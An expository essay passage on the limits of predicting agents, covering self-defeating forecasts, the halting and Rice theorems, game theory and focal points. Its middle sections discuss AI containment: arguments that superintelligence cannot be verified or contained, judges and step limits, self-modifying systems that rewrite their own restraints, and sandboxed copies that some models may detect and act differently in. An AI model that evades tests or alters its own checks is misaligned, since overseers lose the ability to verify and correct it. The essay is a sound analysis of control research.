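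The lamp is also compatible with determinism. A forecaster outside the world, who knew its laws and its state this morning, could correctly write down that the typist will type "dark" and that the lamp will then light up, without affecting anything in the world. The typist cannot type a correct forecast, because the typed word is one of the causes of what the lamp does, and the lamp is wired to do the opposite of what is typed. A deterministic world therefore need not contain anyone who can announce its whole future.

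Takács draws the stronger conclusion that determinism contradicts itself, because an omniscient predictor could not exist even in the abstract. But the lamp obeys fixed laws at every step, and the outside forecaster can describe it without contradiction. The example seems to count only against predictors who are part of the world they predict.

In 1960 the British physicist Donald MacKay considered whether an agent would have to accept a forecast of her own choice. Suppose a scientist has a complete description of a woman's brain and correctly infers from it that she will choose tea. If she then reads the forecast and believes it, her brain changes and the description is no longer accurate. The scientist could make a new forecast that allows for the effect of her believing it, but that forecast would rest on a false description if she did not believe it. MacKay concluded that, until she decides,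 no forecast exists that she would be right to accept and wrong to reject. She may still choose tea after reading the forecast. Scriven thought MacKay had gone too far in denying that there is a single true account of what she will do.

### Who has time to finish the calculation

Lewis and Richardson pointed out in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966) that Scriven's proof tacitly assumes that the predictor and the chooser can both finish their calculations. They called this assumption the "Compatibility Premise" and saw no reason to accept it. The predictor's failure is interesting only if he had enough time and computing power for the task, since otherwise he was just badly equipped. The chooser needs enough to repeat the predictor's calculation. How much each of them needs depends on how much the other can do.

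A crude model shows how the premise can fail. Let *P* and *C* be the numbers of steps the predictor and the chooser can carry out, and suppose each needs at least one more step than the other to finish. The predictor needs *P* ≥ *C* + 1 and the chooser needs *C* ≥ *P* + 1. Together these give *P* ≥ *P* + 2, which is impossible, so they cannot both finish. If the predictor has more steps, he finishes and his forecast comes true, because the chooser runs out of time to discover it. If the chooser has more, the predictor can only guess.

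Without the Compatibility Premise, Scriven's argument shows only that for every predictor there could be some chooser who defeats it. He wanted to show that there could be a single chooser who defeats every predictor. Lewis and Richardson also considered a chooser who can calculate for as long as it takes. Such a chooser would be unpredictable, but if the predictor had unlimited time too, neither would ever stop. They did not accept that endless calculation is possible even in principle.

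Their reply does not help the typist, because the lamp does not have to calculate anything. Even a slow agent can defy a forecast that it sees in time to react. To predict a contrary agent, a forecaster therefore needs to hide the forecast and have more computing power than the agent can use to work out the forecast for itself. The shop from the first section normally meets both conditions with its refund agent, since the shop decides what the agent sees and how long the agent runs.

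### Forecasts that stay true when everyone reads them

Forecasts of elections, harvests and recessions are often public, so they can affect what they predict. In 1954 the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that a public forecast can allow for its own effect. Suppose a pollster publishes a forecast that a share *p* of voters will support a candidate, and a share *f*(*p*) then does. The forecast is correct if *f*(*p*) = *p*. If *f* is continuous, so that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the vote jump, at least one forecast from 0 to 1 is correct.

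The proof uses the difference *g*(*p*) = *f*(*p*) − *p*. Because a share of the vote must lie between 0 and 1, this difference is zero or more when *p* = 0 and zero or less when *p* = 1. A continuous quantity that starts at or above zero and ends at or below it must equal zero somewhere, and at that point *f*(*p*) = *p*. Mathematicians call this value of *p* a fixed point.

Suppose that some of the candidate's supporters stay at home when victory looks safe, so that

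$$f(p) = 0.6 - 0.2p$$

If the pollster publishes 60 per cent, the candidate gets 48 per cent. If the pollster foresees this and publishes 48 per cent instead, the candidate gets 50.4 per cent. To find a forecast that comes true, the pollster has to solve *p* = 0.6 − 0.2*p*, which gives *p* = 0.5. If the pollster publishes 50 per cent, the candidate gets 50 per cent.

To use this method, the pollster has to know how people would vote without the forecast and how they would react to it. Scriven objected that the method works only while voters lack this knowledge, and that a single rich opponent who acquired it could upset the forecast. He also showed that the result need not vary continuously with the forecast. In a race between two candidates, a group of supporters might switch sides when a forecast shows their candidate winning. Suppose the candidate gets 60 per cent of the vote after any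 forecast of 50 per cent or less, and 45 per cent after any higher one. Forecasts up to 50 per cent are then too low and higher ones are too high, so none can be right. If fewer people switched and the result fell only to 55 per cent, a forecast of 55 per cent would be correct.

A single agent's response can jump in the same way. Let *p* be the announced probability that an agent will turn left, and suppose it turns left when *p* is below one half and right otherwise. Then *f* jumps from 1 to 0 and has no fixed point. The best forecast on the Brier score is 50 per cent, the same forecast that someone who knew nothing about the agent would give. An agent that turns left with probability 1 − *p* is also contrary, but its response is continuous and has a fixed point at one half, so a forecast of 50 per cent is correct, though not very useful.

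Some responses have several fixed points. Suppose that when a bank's customers hear a forecast that a share *p* of them will withdraw their money, a share 3*p*² − 2*p*³ do so. Forecasts of 0, 50 and 100 per cent would all come true. An expert who announced that everyone would withdraw their money would be right, but the announcement would have helped cause the bank run. A good record with self-fulfilling forecasts does not show that the forecaster understands the people involved, since a different forecast might also have come true.

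### The halting theorem

A forecaster can avoid all these difficulties by keeping quiet and using a fast enough computer. The theory of computation sets a limit that secrecy does not remove. It concerns the question of whether a given program, once someone starts it on a given input, will eventually stop or will run forever. In 1936 Alan Turing and Alonzo Church independently published proofs that no general procedure answers this question correctly in every case. The proof takes four steps:

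1. Suppose that someone has written a perfect checker, *H*. Given the text of any program and any input, *H* always finishes and correctly prints either "stops" or "runs forever".
2. Use *H* to write another program, *D*. Given the text of a program, *D* uses *H* to find out whether that program would stop if it received its own text as input.
3. If *H* prints "stops", *D* goes into an endless loop. If *H* prints "runs forever", *D* stops.
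4. Now give *D* its own text. If *H* prints "stops", *D* runs forever, and if *H* prints "runs forever", *D* stops. *H* is wrong in both cases, so it was not a perfect checker.

The argument applies to any supposed *H*, so no perfect checker exists. Like Scriven's chooser, *D* repeats the forecaster's calculation and then acts against the result. The race between the two does not weaken the conclusion here, because a perfect checker must finish by definition and *D* can wait until it does. A real checker that never gave a wrong answer would fail to finish when given *D*. Lewis and Richardson's predictor also fails to finish against a chooser with more computing power.

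### Will this program ever make a forbidden refund?

In 1953, the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice extended the theorem from whether a program stops to nearly everything that a program does. According to Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has a given property, if the property concerns the program's inputs and outputs and if some programs have it and others lack it. The theorem does not apply to properties of a program's text, such as whether it has more than a thousand lines, which anyone can check by counting.

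No checker can correctly determine, for every program, whether it will ever refund more than 500 euros without a manager's approval. This is a question about inputs and outputs, and the answer is yes for some programs and no for others. For any calculation, we can write a refund program that first runs the calculation, which has no access to the payment system, and then pays the customer 900 euros without asking anyone. This program makes a forbidden refund if and only if the calculation stops. A checker that was always correct would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

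Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, use the same construction for harm to people. They imagine a control program that lets a superintelligent machine act only if its action will harm nobody. The control program must therefore decide whether running a given program on a given input would cause harm. If it could always decide this, it could also decide whether any calculation stops, which no program can do, by examining a program that runs the calculation and then harms someone. They conclude that no algorithm can contain every such machine. The Max Planck Society presented this result to the public under the headline *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines*, which goes well beyond the theorem.

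The original article is more careful in places. Alfonseca and colleagues accept that people use billions of programs every day without proof that they are safe, and that we are confident for practical purposes that nothing terrible will happen. They also accept that we can look for approximate solutions, although these will have some rate of error. But they doubt that our confidence in ordinary software can carry over to a superintelligent machine.

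The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy advised in 2012 that nobody should ever let an AI out of confinement, and his *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* brings together arguments from several fields that people cannot fully control advanced AI. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* also uses the theorems of Turing and Kurt Gödel to argue that powerful enough AI models will behave unpredictably. The theorems alone do not support that claim. They show that no method works for every program, but a suitable method may still exist for the program that somebody wants to use.

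### From all programs to one program

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge made this point soon after the article by Alfonseca and colleagues appeared. Its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) gives the example of a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then finishes, which is perfectly predictable. Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or disprove every statement in mathematics. Engineers have likewise proved that an operating system meets its specification. The response adds that complex programs may still have unintended consequences, so being able to prove some things about a program does not make it predictable in practice.

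CSER's reply has less force if an agent will run any program that a customer sends it. The agent's own text may be short and fixed, but no general method could tell which messages lead to a forbidden refund, because a message can contain any program. It is easier to show that a guarantee against such refunds would be false, since some customer could send a program that makes one. Alfonseca and colleagues assume a machine much like this because they think a superintelligence would have to be able to run arbitrary programs. CSER answers that engineers could design an AI that does not. People can also carry out any program with pencil and paper, and we don't conclude that their conduct is unpredictable in principle.

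Proving whether even one small program ever stops can take a great deal of work. A "busy beaver" is a simple theoretical machine that starts with a blank tape, writes as many symbols as any machine of its size can, and then stops. Alfonseca and colleagues report that the best known machine with five internal states wrote 4,098 symbols in 47,176,870 steps, and that about forty other five-state machines seemed to run forever, though nobody had proved it. They took this as a sign of how hard it would be to check a superintelligence. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge proved whether each of the remaining five-state machines stops, and confirmed the record. The general problem of whether a program stops is still undecidable, and the collaboration's success shows only that people can solve it for particular machines with enough work.

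Another reply is to limit how long the system can run. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, observe that an ordinary neural network of fixed size carries out a fixed amount of calculation and then stops. If its input is *L* bits long, there are 2<sup>*L*</sup> possible inputs, and a checker could in principle try them all. The refund question is then decidable, and the limit on prediction becomes a practical one. A message of only 100 characters, at 8 bits each, can take 2<sup>800</sup> forms (more than 10<sup>240</sup>), too many for any computer that anyone could build to check one by one.

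An agent runs its model again and again and acts on the results. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, an earlier version of the paper, point out that this loop may never end, even though each pass through the network does. They suggest a counter that forces the agent to stop after a set number of steps. The refund agent, for instance, might have to hand a case to a member of staff after fifty steps. They stress that the counter makes it possible for an algorithm to determine whether the agent will behave well, but does not make the agent behave well.

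Melo and colleagues recommend building systems from parts with proven properties, combined in ways that preserve those properties, rather than trying all the inputs. One simple design passes everything the model produces to a second program, the judge. If the judge rejects an output, the system replaces it with a harmless one. Every output of the system then meets the judge's standard, whatever the model produces. The shop's payment system works the same way when it blocks a large transfer.

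Melo and colleagues admit that the main difficulty is writing the judge. A judge that examines one payment at a time would still miss a refund split into two payments. If the shop wrote a judge that added up all the payments for each order, a customer might then split the claim across two orders. The proof for each judge covers only what the shop thought to forbid.

In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) accepts that an algorithm can check any one finite system, but argues that this may take an impossible amount of computing in the worst case. He compares the task with chess, which is finite but has about 10<sup>44</sup> positions. He also cites a theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950, which implies that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary safety property holds in every possible finite configuration.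 This second point matters mainly if the system can change its own design, because an operator who runs one known configuration does not need an answer for all of them.

Gumbau Mezquita therefore turns to systems that rewrite themselves. He proves that, for certain kinds of self-modification, no algorithm can decide for every system whether the next version will be as safe as the present one, even if an operator has shown that the present one is safe. The proof applies Rice's theorem to the property "stays safe after the change" rather than "is safe". He infers that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate of safety. He also argues that asking a second AI to supervise the first would not help, because a supervisor capable of the job would need checking as well.

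The inference seems too strong. A refund agent might rewrite its own instructions every week and treat customers differently each time, but the guarantee about single transfers would still hold if a payment system that the agent cannot alter blocks every large transfer. Gumbau Mezquita's theorem rules out a general method for judging every self-modification in advance, but it does not prevent engineers from restricting the agent to modifications they can judge. His argument is more serious for systems that can rewrite everything, including the part meant to restrain them.

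### Running a copy

Someone who has no proof about a program can still run it and observe what it does. Turing wrote in 1950 that machines often surprised him, largely because he had not done enough calculation to decide what to expect of them. An AI system consists of stored numbers and instructions, so its operator can do the whole calculation by running an exact copy on the same input. On large parallel computers, tiny rounding differences can make two runs diverge, but engineers can prevent this if they accept a slower system.

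A developer can return an AI system to its starting point a thousand times and change one word of the customer's message each time. Nobody can do this with a person, because no method exists for copying the state of a living brain, and a person who repeats an interview remembers the first one. For a single, fully specified situation, this gives the developer as good a prediction of the agent's action as anyone could want, without a theory of why the agent acts as it does.

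Running a copy can reveal a forbidden refund but cannot always rule one out, as the halting theorem would lead us to expect. If the copy makes a forbidden refund on its fifth step, the operator knows that the original would too, but if it has made none after a million steps, the operator still does not know what it would do on the next one. If the agent has a step limit, the operator can find out what it would do with any one message by running the copy until it stops or reaches the limit.

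Running a copy also takes as much calculation as the act it forecasts, so the forecast arrives in time only if the copy starts earlier or runs faster. The copy must do no damage, and Alfonseca and colleagues note that a program for checking harm has to simulate the machine in isolation from the outside world. The shop must therefore connect the copy to an imitation of the payment system. If the imitation answers more slowly than the real one, or contains obviously invented customers, the copy no longer receives the same input as the original. Some models may notice such differences and change their behaviour.

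For these reasons, predicting an AI agent by running a copy amounts to testing it. A shop that tries the copy on 10,000 invented claims knows what the agent would do with each of those claims, but not what it would do with the messages real customers will write tomorrow. The shop could hold back each real message for a few seconds, run the copy on it, and release the message to the agent only if the copy behaves well. It would then know each of the agent's acts only moments before it happened.

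## Rational players predicting each other: game theory and Thomas Schelling

The shop can run a copy of its refund agent without worrying that the agent is trying to outguess the shop. In a chase or a poker game, each side tries to predict what the other will do and knows that the other is doing the same. In 1935 the Austrian economist Oskar Morgenstern illustrated the difficulty with a scene from Arthur Conan Doyle's "The Final Problem". Sherlock Holmes is fleeing from Professor Moriarty on a train from London to Dover that stops at Canterbury. Holmes expects Moriarty to hire a faster train and wait for him at Dover, so he gets off at Canterbury and escapes.

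Morgenstern pointed out that if Moriarty had foreseen this, Moriarty would have gone to Canterbury. If Holmes had foreseen that, he would have stayed on the train to Dover, and if Moriarty had thought one step further, he would have been waiting there. Morgenstern concluded that further thinking cannot end this chain, and that the two men can end it only by making an arbitrary decision.

### Matching pennies

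The game of matching pennies has the same structure. Two players, A and B, each secretly turn a penny to heads or tails, then reveal them at the same time. A wins a dollar from B if the pennies match, and B wins a dollar from A if they don't.

| | B shows heads | B shows tails |
|---|---|---|
| A shows heads | A wins $1 | B wins $1 |
| A shows tails | B wins $1 | A wins $1 |

Suppose someone claimed to deduce from these payoffs that A will show heads. B could make the same deduction and would show tails, but then A would do better to show tails too. In each of the four boxes, one player would rather have done something else, so there is no pair of definite actions that both players could foresee and still want to carry out.

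Game theorists avoid this problem by predicting probabilities. Let *q* be the probability that B shows heads. On average, A gains *q* − (1 − *q*) = 2*q* − 1 dollars by showing heads and 1 − 2*q* dollars by showing tails. If *q* is above one half, A should always show heads, but then B should never show heads, which contradicts the assumption about *q*. If *q* is below one half, A should always show tails, but then B should always show heads, which is also a contradiction. So *q* must be ½, and by the same argument A must also show heads with probability ½. When both players choose this way, neither can gain by changing only their own strategy. This is called a Nash equilibrium, after the mathematician John Nash, who proved in 1950 that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one.

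In *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), John von Neumann and Morgenstern worked out the equilibrium for Holmes and Moriarty. They gave Moriarty 100 points for catching Holmes, −50 if Holmes gets away through Dover, and 0 if Holmes gets off at Canterbury while Moriarty goes to Dover. In equilibrium, Moriarty goes to Dover with 60 per cent probability, Holmes gets off at Canterbury with 60 per cent probability, and they meet 48 per cent of the time. These probabilities are exact, but nobody can work out from them which station Holmes will choose.

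The equilibrium also doesn't explain why A would choose at random. If B chooses heads or tails at random with equal probability, A gains as much on average from one as from the other.

### Why watching the opponent may not help

Foster and Young, in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (2001), proved that players can fail to learn to predict each other even if they play forever. Their example is matching pennies with different prizes. If both players show heads, B buys A an ice cream cone, and if both show tails, B buys A a milk shake. If A shows heads and B tails, A buys B a coke, and if A shows tails and B heads, A buys B a bag of chips. They play once a day. Their tastes never change, and each player knows only their own.

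Suppose first that the players care only about today's prize. The argument then goes as follows:

1. After watching B for ten days, A forecasts that B will probably show tails. A wants to match, so A will certainly show tails.
2. If B forecasts well, B expects this and shows heads. A's forecast was wrong.
3. The same thing happens with any other pair of definite actions. If both players forecast well, at least one of them must therefore be choosing at random.
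4. A rational player chooses at random only if both actions are worth exactly the same. Suppose B thinks that A will show heads with probability 0.127. B's utilities *u* for the four outcomes must then satisfy

$$0.127\,u(\text{buy cone}) + 0.873\,u(\text{eat chips}) = 0.127\,u(\text{drink coke}) + 0.873\,u(\text{buy shake})$$

5. Only finitely many sequences of play are possible in ten days, so B can have arrived at only finitely many forecasts. B's tastes could lie anywhere in a continuous range. The probability that they fit one of those few equations exactly is zero.
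6. Both players therefore almost certainly choose definite actions, and at least one of them has made a bad forecast. The next day is no different.

The economist James Jordan had already used this kind of argument in 1993 for players who do not look ahead. Foster and Young extended it to players who plan for the future, and who might give up a prize today to learn something about the opponent. Their theorem makes these assumptions:

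- The underlying game has two players and finitely many actions, and what one player wins the other loses. In each of its equilibria, both players use all of their actions with some probability.
- Before play begins, chance changes each payoff by a small amount, drawn independently from a continuous distribution. The range of these changes is small enough, and they stay fixed from then on. Both players know the distribution, but each sees only their own payoffs.
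- The players repeat the game forever, see every past action and base their forecasts of each other only on those actions.
- Both are perfectly rational, which here means that from every point onwards a player's strategy gives the highest expected total payoff, given that player's forecasts. Later payoffs count for less than earlier ones.

A player "learns to predict" if the forecasts become accurate on average over time. If *p<sub>t</sub>* is the forecast probability of the opponent's actions in round *t*, and *q<sub>t</sub>* is the probability with which the opponent actually chooses them, this means that

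$$\lim_{T \to \infty} \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} |p_t - q_t|^2 = 0$$

This is a lenient standard, since a player may make occasional bad forecasts and needs to know only the odds. Even so, for almost all payoffs, at least one player never learns to predict, with probability one. Play also fails to come close to an equilibrium. The theorem holds whatever the players believe at the start and however they learn.

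Players who plan ahead make the proof harder, because they might settle into complicated patterns that are predictable for a while. Foster and Young suppose that both players forecast well for a long stretch. One player's gain is nearly the other's loss, so neither can expect to gain much. A player whose next action was nearly certain would let the other win that round, so both must be choosing at random in every round. To do so, a player must be exactly indifferent between, say, many heads in a row and many tails in a row, which is almost never the case with randomly drawn payoffs.

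This failure concerns the two players, and an observer may do better. Foster and Young mention a simple learning rule in which each player assumes that the opponent will keep playing each move as often as in the past, and chooses the best response. In games like matching pennies, the long-run frequencies then approach the equilibrium, so an observer could predict accurately how often each move will be made, even if neither player ever learns to forecast the other.

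The theorem also depends on a very strict idea of rationality. A player who prefers heads by a billionth of a cent has to show heads every time. People are not so exacting, and Foster and Young dropped this requirement in a later paper, *Learning, Hypothesis Testing, and Nash Equilibrium* (2003). In their model, players choose nearly the best response to their hypothesis about the opponent. They test the hypothesis against recent play and adopt a new one when it fails. They spend almost all of the time close to an equilibrium. A nearly rational player can shift gradually from heads to tails as the forecast changes, without the sudden jump that made forecasting impossible. Similarly, the pollster in the previous section could find a correct forecast when voters responded smoothly.

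### Beliefs with a grain of truth

Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer had proved a more hopeful result in 1993. Their players are Bayesian, meaning they start with a probability for each strategy the opponent might be using and revise these probabilities as they watch. The players learn to predict each other if each gives some positive probability, however small, to the opponent's actual strategy, a condition Kalai and Lehrer called a "grain of truth".

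The grain of truth condition is hard to satisfy. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives an example from the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player always does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. Suppose each player believes that the other will cooperate until some fixed round, or until someone defects, and will then defect forever. The best response to this belief is a strategy of the same kind, so each belief contains a grain of truth. If the players also consider it possible that the opponent will copy their last move, the best response is no longer among the strategies they consider. Leike and colleagues describe this as typical, because a Bayesian agent usually has to be more powerful than whatever it is predicting. Two agents cannot each be more powerful than the other, and Scriven's predictor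 and chooser faced the same problem.

Matching pennies with unknown tastes shows the same problem. Suppose each player believes that the other is tossing a biased coin and tries to learn the bias. The best response to such a belief is almost always to play heads or tails with certainty, so neither player is tossing a coin and both are trying to learn a bias that doesn't exist. Foster and Young credit John Nachbar with the general point that it is hard to find plausible beliefs that include the opponent's best response.

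Leike and colleagues avoided the problem with an imaginary device called a reflective oracle. A program can query it about whether some program, possibly itself, will print 1 with a probability above a given number. A contrary program could use the oracle to find out which of 0 and 1 it is more likely to print, and then print the other. Any definite answer would be false. The oracle may answer at random in such cases, so it returns 0 or 1 with equal probability. The program then prints each half the time, and neither answer is false, because neither output is more likely. The random answers contain too little information to solve the halting problem, so the oracle does not conflict with Turing's theorem.

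Leike and colleagues used this device to describe a set of strategies that contains every strategy a computer could carry out, as well as the best responses to beliefs about the set. Each agent can therefore allow for others as capable as itself. Agents that do not know the rules of the game also need to explore. In the paper they do this by Thompson sampling, in which an agent picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by probability, and acts on it for a while. Such agents approach an equilibrium in any game that a computer could simulate.

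In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) found that the earlier paper had not fully solved Kalai and Lehrer's problem, in which the players know the game and use ordinary Bayesian reasoning, and they supplied the missing proof. In repeated matching pennies, players who care mostly about the current round end up choosing heads and tails at random, about equally often.

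This result is compatible with Foster and Young's because the assumptions differ. Foster and Young let the payoffs change randomly by any real number, which makes exact ties vanishingly unlikely. Wyeth and colleagues do not allow such changes, and their oracle has enough influence on the players' beliefs to make two actions exactly equal in value. Wyeth and colleagues show that such beliefs can exist, but give no practical way to form them. A computer can approximate the oracle's answers more and more closely, but the user never knows how close the approximation is. The players also rely on the same oracle, which Wyeth and colleagues describe as selecting a fixed point that all the players know, and people usually have no such oracle.

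### Meeting without a plan

If Holmes and Moriarty wanted to meet, both getting off at Canterbury would be an equilibrium, and so would both going to Dover. Each man would be happy to get off wherever the other did, but neither could tell from the payoffs where that would be. Thomas Schelling (1960), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, argued that people often solve such problems by looking for something that stands out, which he called a focal point. A couple who lose each other in a department store might both think of the lost-and-found counter.

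Schelling tried a series of puzzles on what he called an "unscientific sample" of people. They could not communicate, and each person succeeded only if they gave the same answer as a partner or the rest of the group.

| Task | Answers |
|---|---|
| Name heads or tails | 36 people chose heads and 6 chose tails |
| Circle one of 7, 100, 13, 26, 99 and 555 | 37 of 41 chose one of the first three, with 7 slightly ahead of 100 |
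| Tick one of 16 squares in a four-by-four grid | 24 of 41 ticked the top left square, and all but 3 of the others chose squares on the same diagonal |
| Choose a place to meet in New York City | More than half chose Grand Central Station |
| Choose a time for that meeting | Nearly everyone chose noon |
| Write a positive number | Two-fifths wrote 1 |
| Name a sum of money, to be paid if the sums match | 12 of 41 named $1,000,000 |
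| Divide $100 into two piles | 36 of 41 made the piles equal |

The coordination index measures how well a group does at such a task. It is the probability that two people drawn at random from the group gave the same answer. If *n* people answer and *m<sub>j</sub>* of them choose answer *j*, the index is

$$CI = \sum_{j} \frac{m_j\,(m_j - 1)}{n\,(n - 1)}$$

For the grid, the people who ticked the top left square contribute 24 × 23 / (41 × 40) to the index, so it is at least 0.34. Two people who ticked squares at random would match with a probability of one in sixteen, or about 0.06.

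People also coordinated when their interests differed. In one version of heads or tails, one partner received $3 and the other $2 if both chose heads, and the amounts were reversed if both chose tails. Among those who would gain more from heads, 16 of 22 chose it, but so did 15 of the 22 who would gain more from tails. Thomas Schelling observed that people often accept the less favourable option because they know the other person expects them to.

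### What deduction leaves out

The payoffs of the grid game show that the players should match, but not on which square. Matching on any of the sixteen squares gives the same payoff, so the payoffs alone give no reason to choose one over another. Thomas Schelling concluded that the principles of successful play "cannot be derived by purely analytical means from *a priori* considerations", and compared the attempt to proving by formal deduction that a joke is funny. He thought that a theorist can work out what one rational mind will decide, but needs at least two people to discover whether one will take a hint from the other.

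Mathematics can describe focal points once someone has found them. In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) score each equilibrium by how much it stands out and define the focal point as the one with the highest score. But they add that the scoring function is unknown and depends heavily on context, so researchers have to run experiments to measure coordination. Thomas Schelling, for example, suspected that Grand Central Station was a popular choice because he had asked people in New Haven, Connecticut, whose trains to New York arrive there.

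Payoffs alone can sometimes indicate which equilibrium players will choose. *Focal Points and Payoff Information* reports that people reliably coordinate on an equilibrium that is better for everyone, as long as their interests don't conflict. Even then, choosing the equilibrium that pays everyone more can conflict with choosing the safer option. In the "stag hunt", two hunters get 4 points each if both hunt a stag and 2 each if both hunt a hare. If they choose differently, the one who hunts the hare gets 3 and the other gets nothing. Both outcomes in which they choose alike are equilibria. Hunting the stag together pays more, but a hunter should expect to gain by choosing the stag only if the probability that the other will do the same is above two-thirds, and the payoffs don't show how much the hunters trust each other.

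Some game theorists disliked Thomas Schelling's approach. Abbey (1991), in *Reading Between the Matrices*, recalls that Martin Shubik wanted most of the references to game theory removed from Schelling's book because it made so little use of the formal methods. Abbey argues that the book undermines those methods, since its explanations rely on details of the players' situation that a formal model leaves out. Abbey describes the tension fairly, but this does not count against the finding that people match each other's choices far more often than they would by chance.

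The evidence also became more rigorous. *The Nature of Salience* (Mehta, Starmer and Sugden, 1994) compared people who simply gave an answer with people who tried to match a partner. Those trying to match concentrated on fewer answers, which suggests that they were looking for something that would stand out to both partners rather than just stating what came to mind. *Focal Points in Pure Coordination Games* (1994), by the same three economists, used games whose equilibria differed only in the labels on the choices.

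This limit on deduction is narrower than F. W. J. Schelling's claim that we know a person's character only from their deeds. Somebody who has seen the answers from New Haven can make a good guess at what a stranger from the same town will say, without having seen the stranger do anything. The guess relies on experience of other people, so it is a priori only in the looser sense.

### Whether language models find the same focal points

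Language models learn from text that people wrote, so they might share our sense of what stands out. Aharon and colleagues tested more than twenty models on questions that earlier researchers had put to about fifty people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. There were 14 questions for each city, in three versions that asked participants to pick any answer, guess a partner's answer, or try to coordinate with a partner.

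The models in the main comparison agreed with each other more than people did when the task was just to pick an answer, but their lead shrank in the other two versions. When the task was to coordinate, the models remained competitive on the Amsterdam questions, but people did clearly better on the Nottingham ones, where the models tended to choose central options and people used a wider range of cues. Asking the models for the option most culturally relevant to humans raised their scores to the human level or above, but asking for the option most salient to humans made little difference.

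These scores measure how often models agree with one another, so a group of models could score perfectly by all choosing an answer that no person would give. A second experiment tested more directly whether models could coordinate with people, using choices that students had made in an earlier study. Each player assigned each disk on a board to one of the two players. If both assigned a disk to the same player, that player received its value. Otherwise, both received a penalty. With ordinary instructions, the larger of two related models earned an average of 28.5 points against the students' recorded choices, about the same as the smaller one. A developer who compared only the models' earnings would have missed that the students averaged 32.0 points with the larger model and 18.8 with the smaller one.

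More reasoning did not help the models coordinate on the city questions, and sometimes it made them worse. One model, GPT-oss-120B, often wrote a long justification and then chose the first option in a list the researchers had shuffled. These results are what one would expect if Thomas Schelling was right that players cannot deduce the missing information. They could also reflect a weakness of these particular models, since the reasoning comparison covered only two.

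The repeated prisoner's dilemma has many equilibria too, and models have differed widely in how they play it. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 were more cooperative than people and slow to retaliate. Llama 3 exploited any opponent that did not always cooperate, and GPT-4 defected forever after its opponent's first defection. These models are old now, and the survey adds that extra information in the prompt can easily change how models play. Still, the payoffs were the same for each model, so nobody could have predicted these differences from the rules of the game.

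### Players who want to be predictable

Foster and Young's players fail to predict each other even though they can watch each other forever, whereas Thomas Schelling's players would fail if they relied on deduction alone. The two results concern different games. In matching pennies, a player starts to lose once the opponent discovers a pattern in their play, so players soon abandon any pattern worth discovering. In a coordination game, both players want to be predictable, and a single success may be all the observation they need, as when a couple who once found each other at the lost-and-found counter know to go there next time.

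The shop's refund agent deals with both kinds of customer. An honest customer with a broken coffee machine wants to know what evidence the agent expects and will gladly send it. A fraudster looks for a kind of claim that the agent never checks, and switches to another when the agent starts checking it. Past frauds are therefore a poor guide to the next one. The shop can instead have the agent demand a photograph for a random third of all claims, so that fraudsters can't predict which claims it will check.

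## Predicting an agent more capable than the predictor

Holmes and Moriarty were evenly matched, so neither could rely on out-thinking the other. Prediction seems even harder when the agent is cleverer than the predictor. The mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge met this problem when he tried to write about a human with artificially amplified intelligence. *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in the online encyclopaedia Arbital, quotes him recalling that the editor John Campbell rejected the attempt and told him nobody could write such a story. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) applied the lesson to the real future. He expected machines to overtake human intelligence, and reported that writers who tried to imagine what would follow felt "an opaque wall" in front of them.

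### The argument from superior capability

The usual example is Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Suppose that Anna is an ordinary club player. The argument then goes as follows:

1. Deep Blue plays better chess than Anna.
2. Suppose that in every position, before she has to move, Anna can work out exactly which move Deep Blue would make.
3. She could then make those moves in her own games, and would play as well as Deep Blue.
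4. This contradicts the first premise, so there are positions in which Anna cannot work out Deep Blue's move.

Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* adds two conditions. The game must be too complicated for perfect play, since anyone who has mastered noughts and crosses can play it as well as the cleverest opponent. The predictor must also work without a machine's help.

This conclusion is compatible with Anna predicting many, or even most, of Deep Blue's moves. If Deep Blue has only one legal move, she can predict it with certainty, and if it can capture a queen for nothing, she will usually be right to expect the capture. A stronger player may even be easier to predict in such positions, because a weaker one might overlook the capture.

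In *Unpredictability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2019) extends the argument from chess to decisions in general. He defines a superintelligence as a system smarter than any person. He argues that anyone who could accurately predict its decisions could make the same decisions and would therefore be as smart as the system, which contradicts the definition. He accepts that statistical forecasts of its behaviour could still do better than chance.

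A safety guarantee need not rest on predicting an agent's actions, as the shop's payment system showed. Yampolskiy's conclusion that unpredictability will make completely safe AI impossible forever therefore does not follow. There may be other reasons to doubt that a barrier like the payment system would hold against a superintelligence, but they concern what the superintelligence could do to the barrier, which is not part of the proof by contradiction.

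The third step of the argument, from predicting to playing, has had something close to an experimental test. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) took positions from 10 million human chess games and had Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, estimate the chance of winning after each legal move. They then trained neural networks to predict these estimates. Each network plays the move with the highest predicted chance of winning, without searching through possible continuations as Stockfish does. As the argument requires, learning to predict produced skilled play, and the largest network reached grandmaster level against people on the website Lichess.

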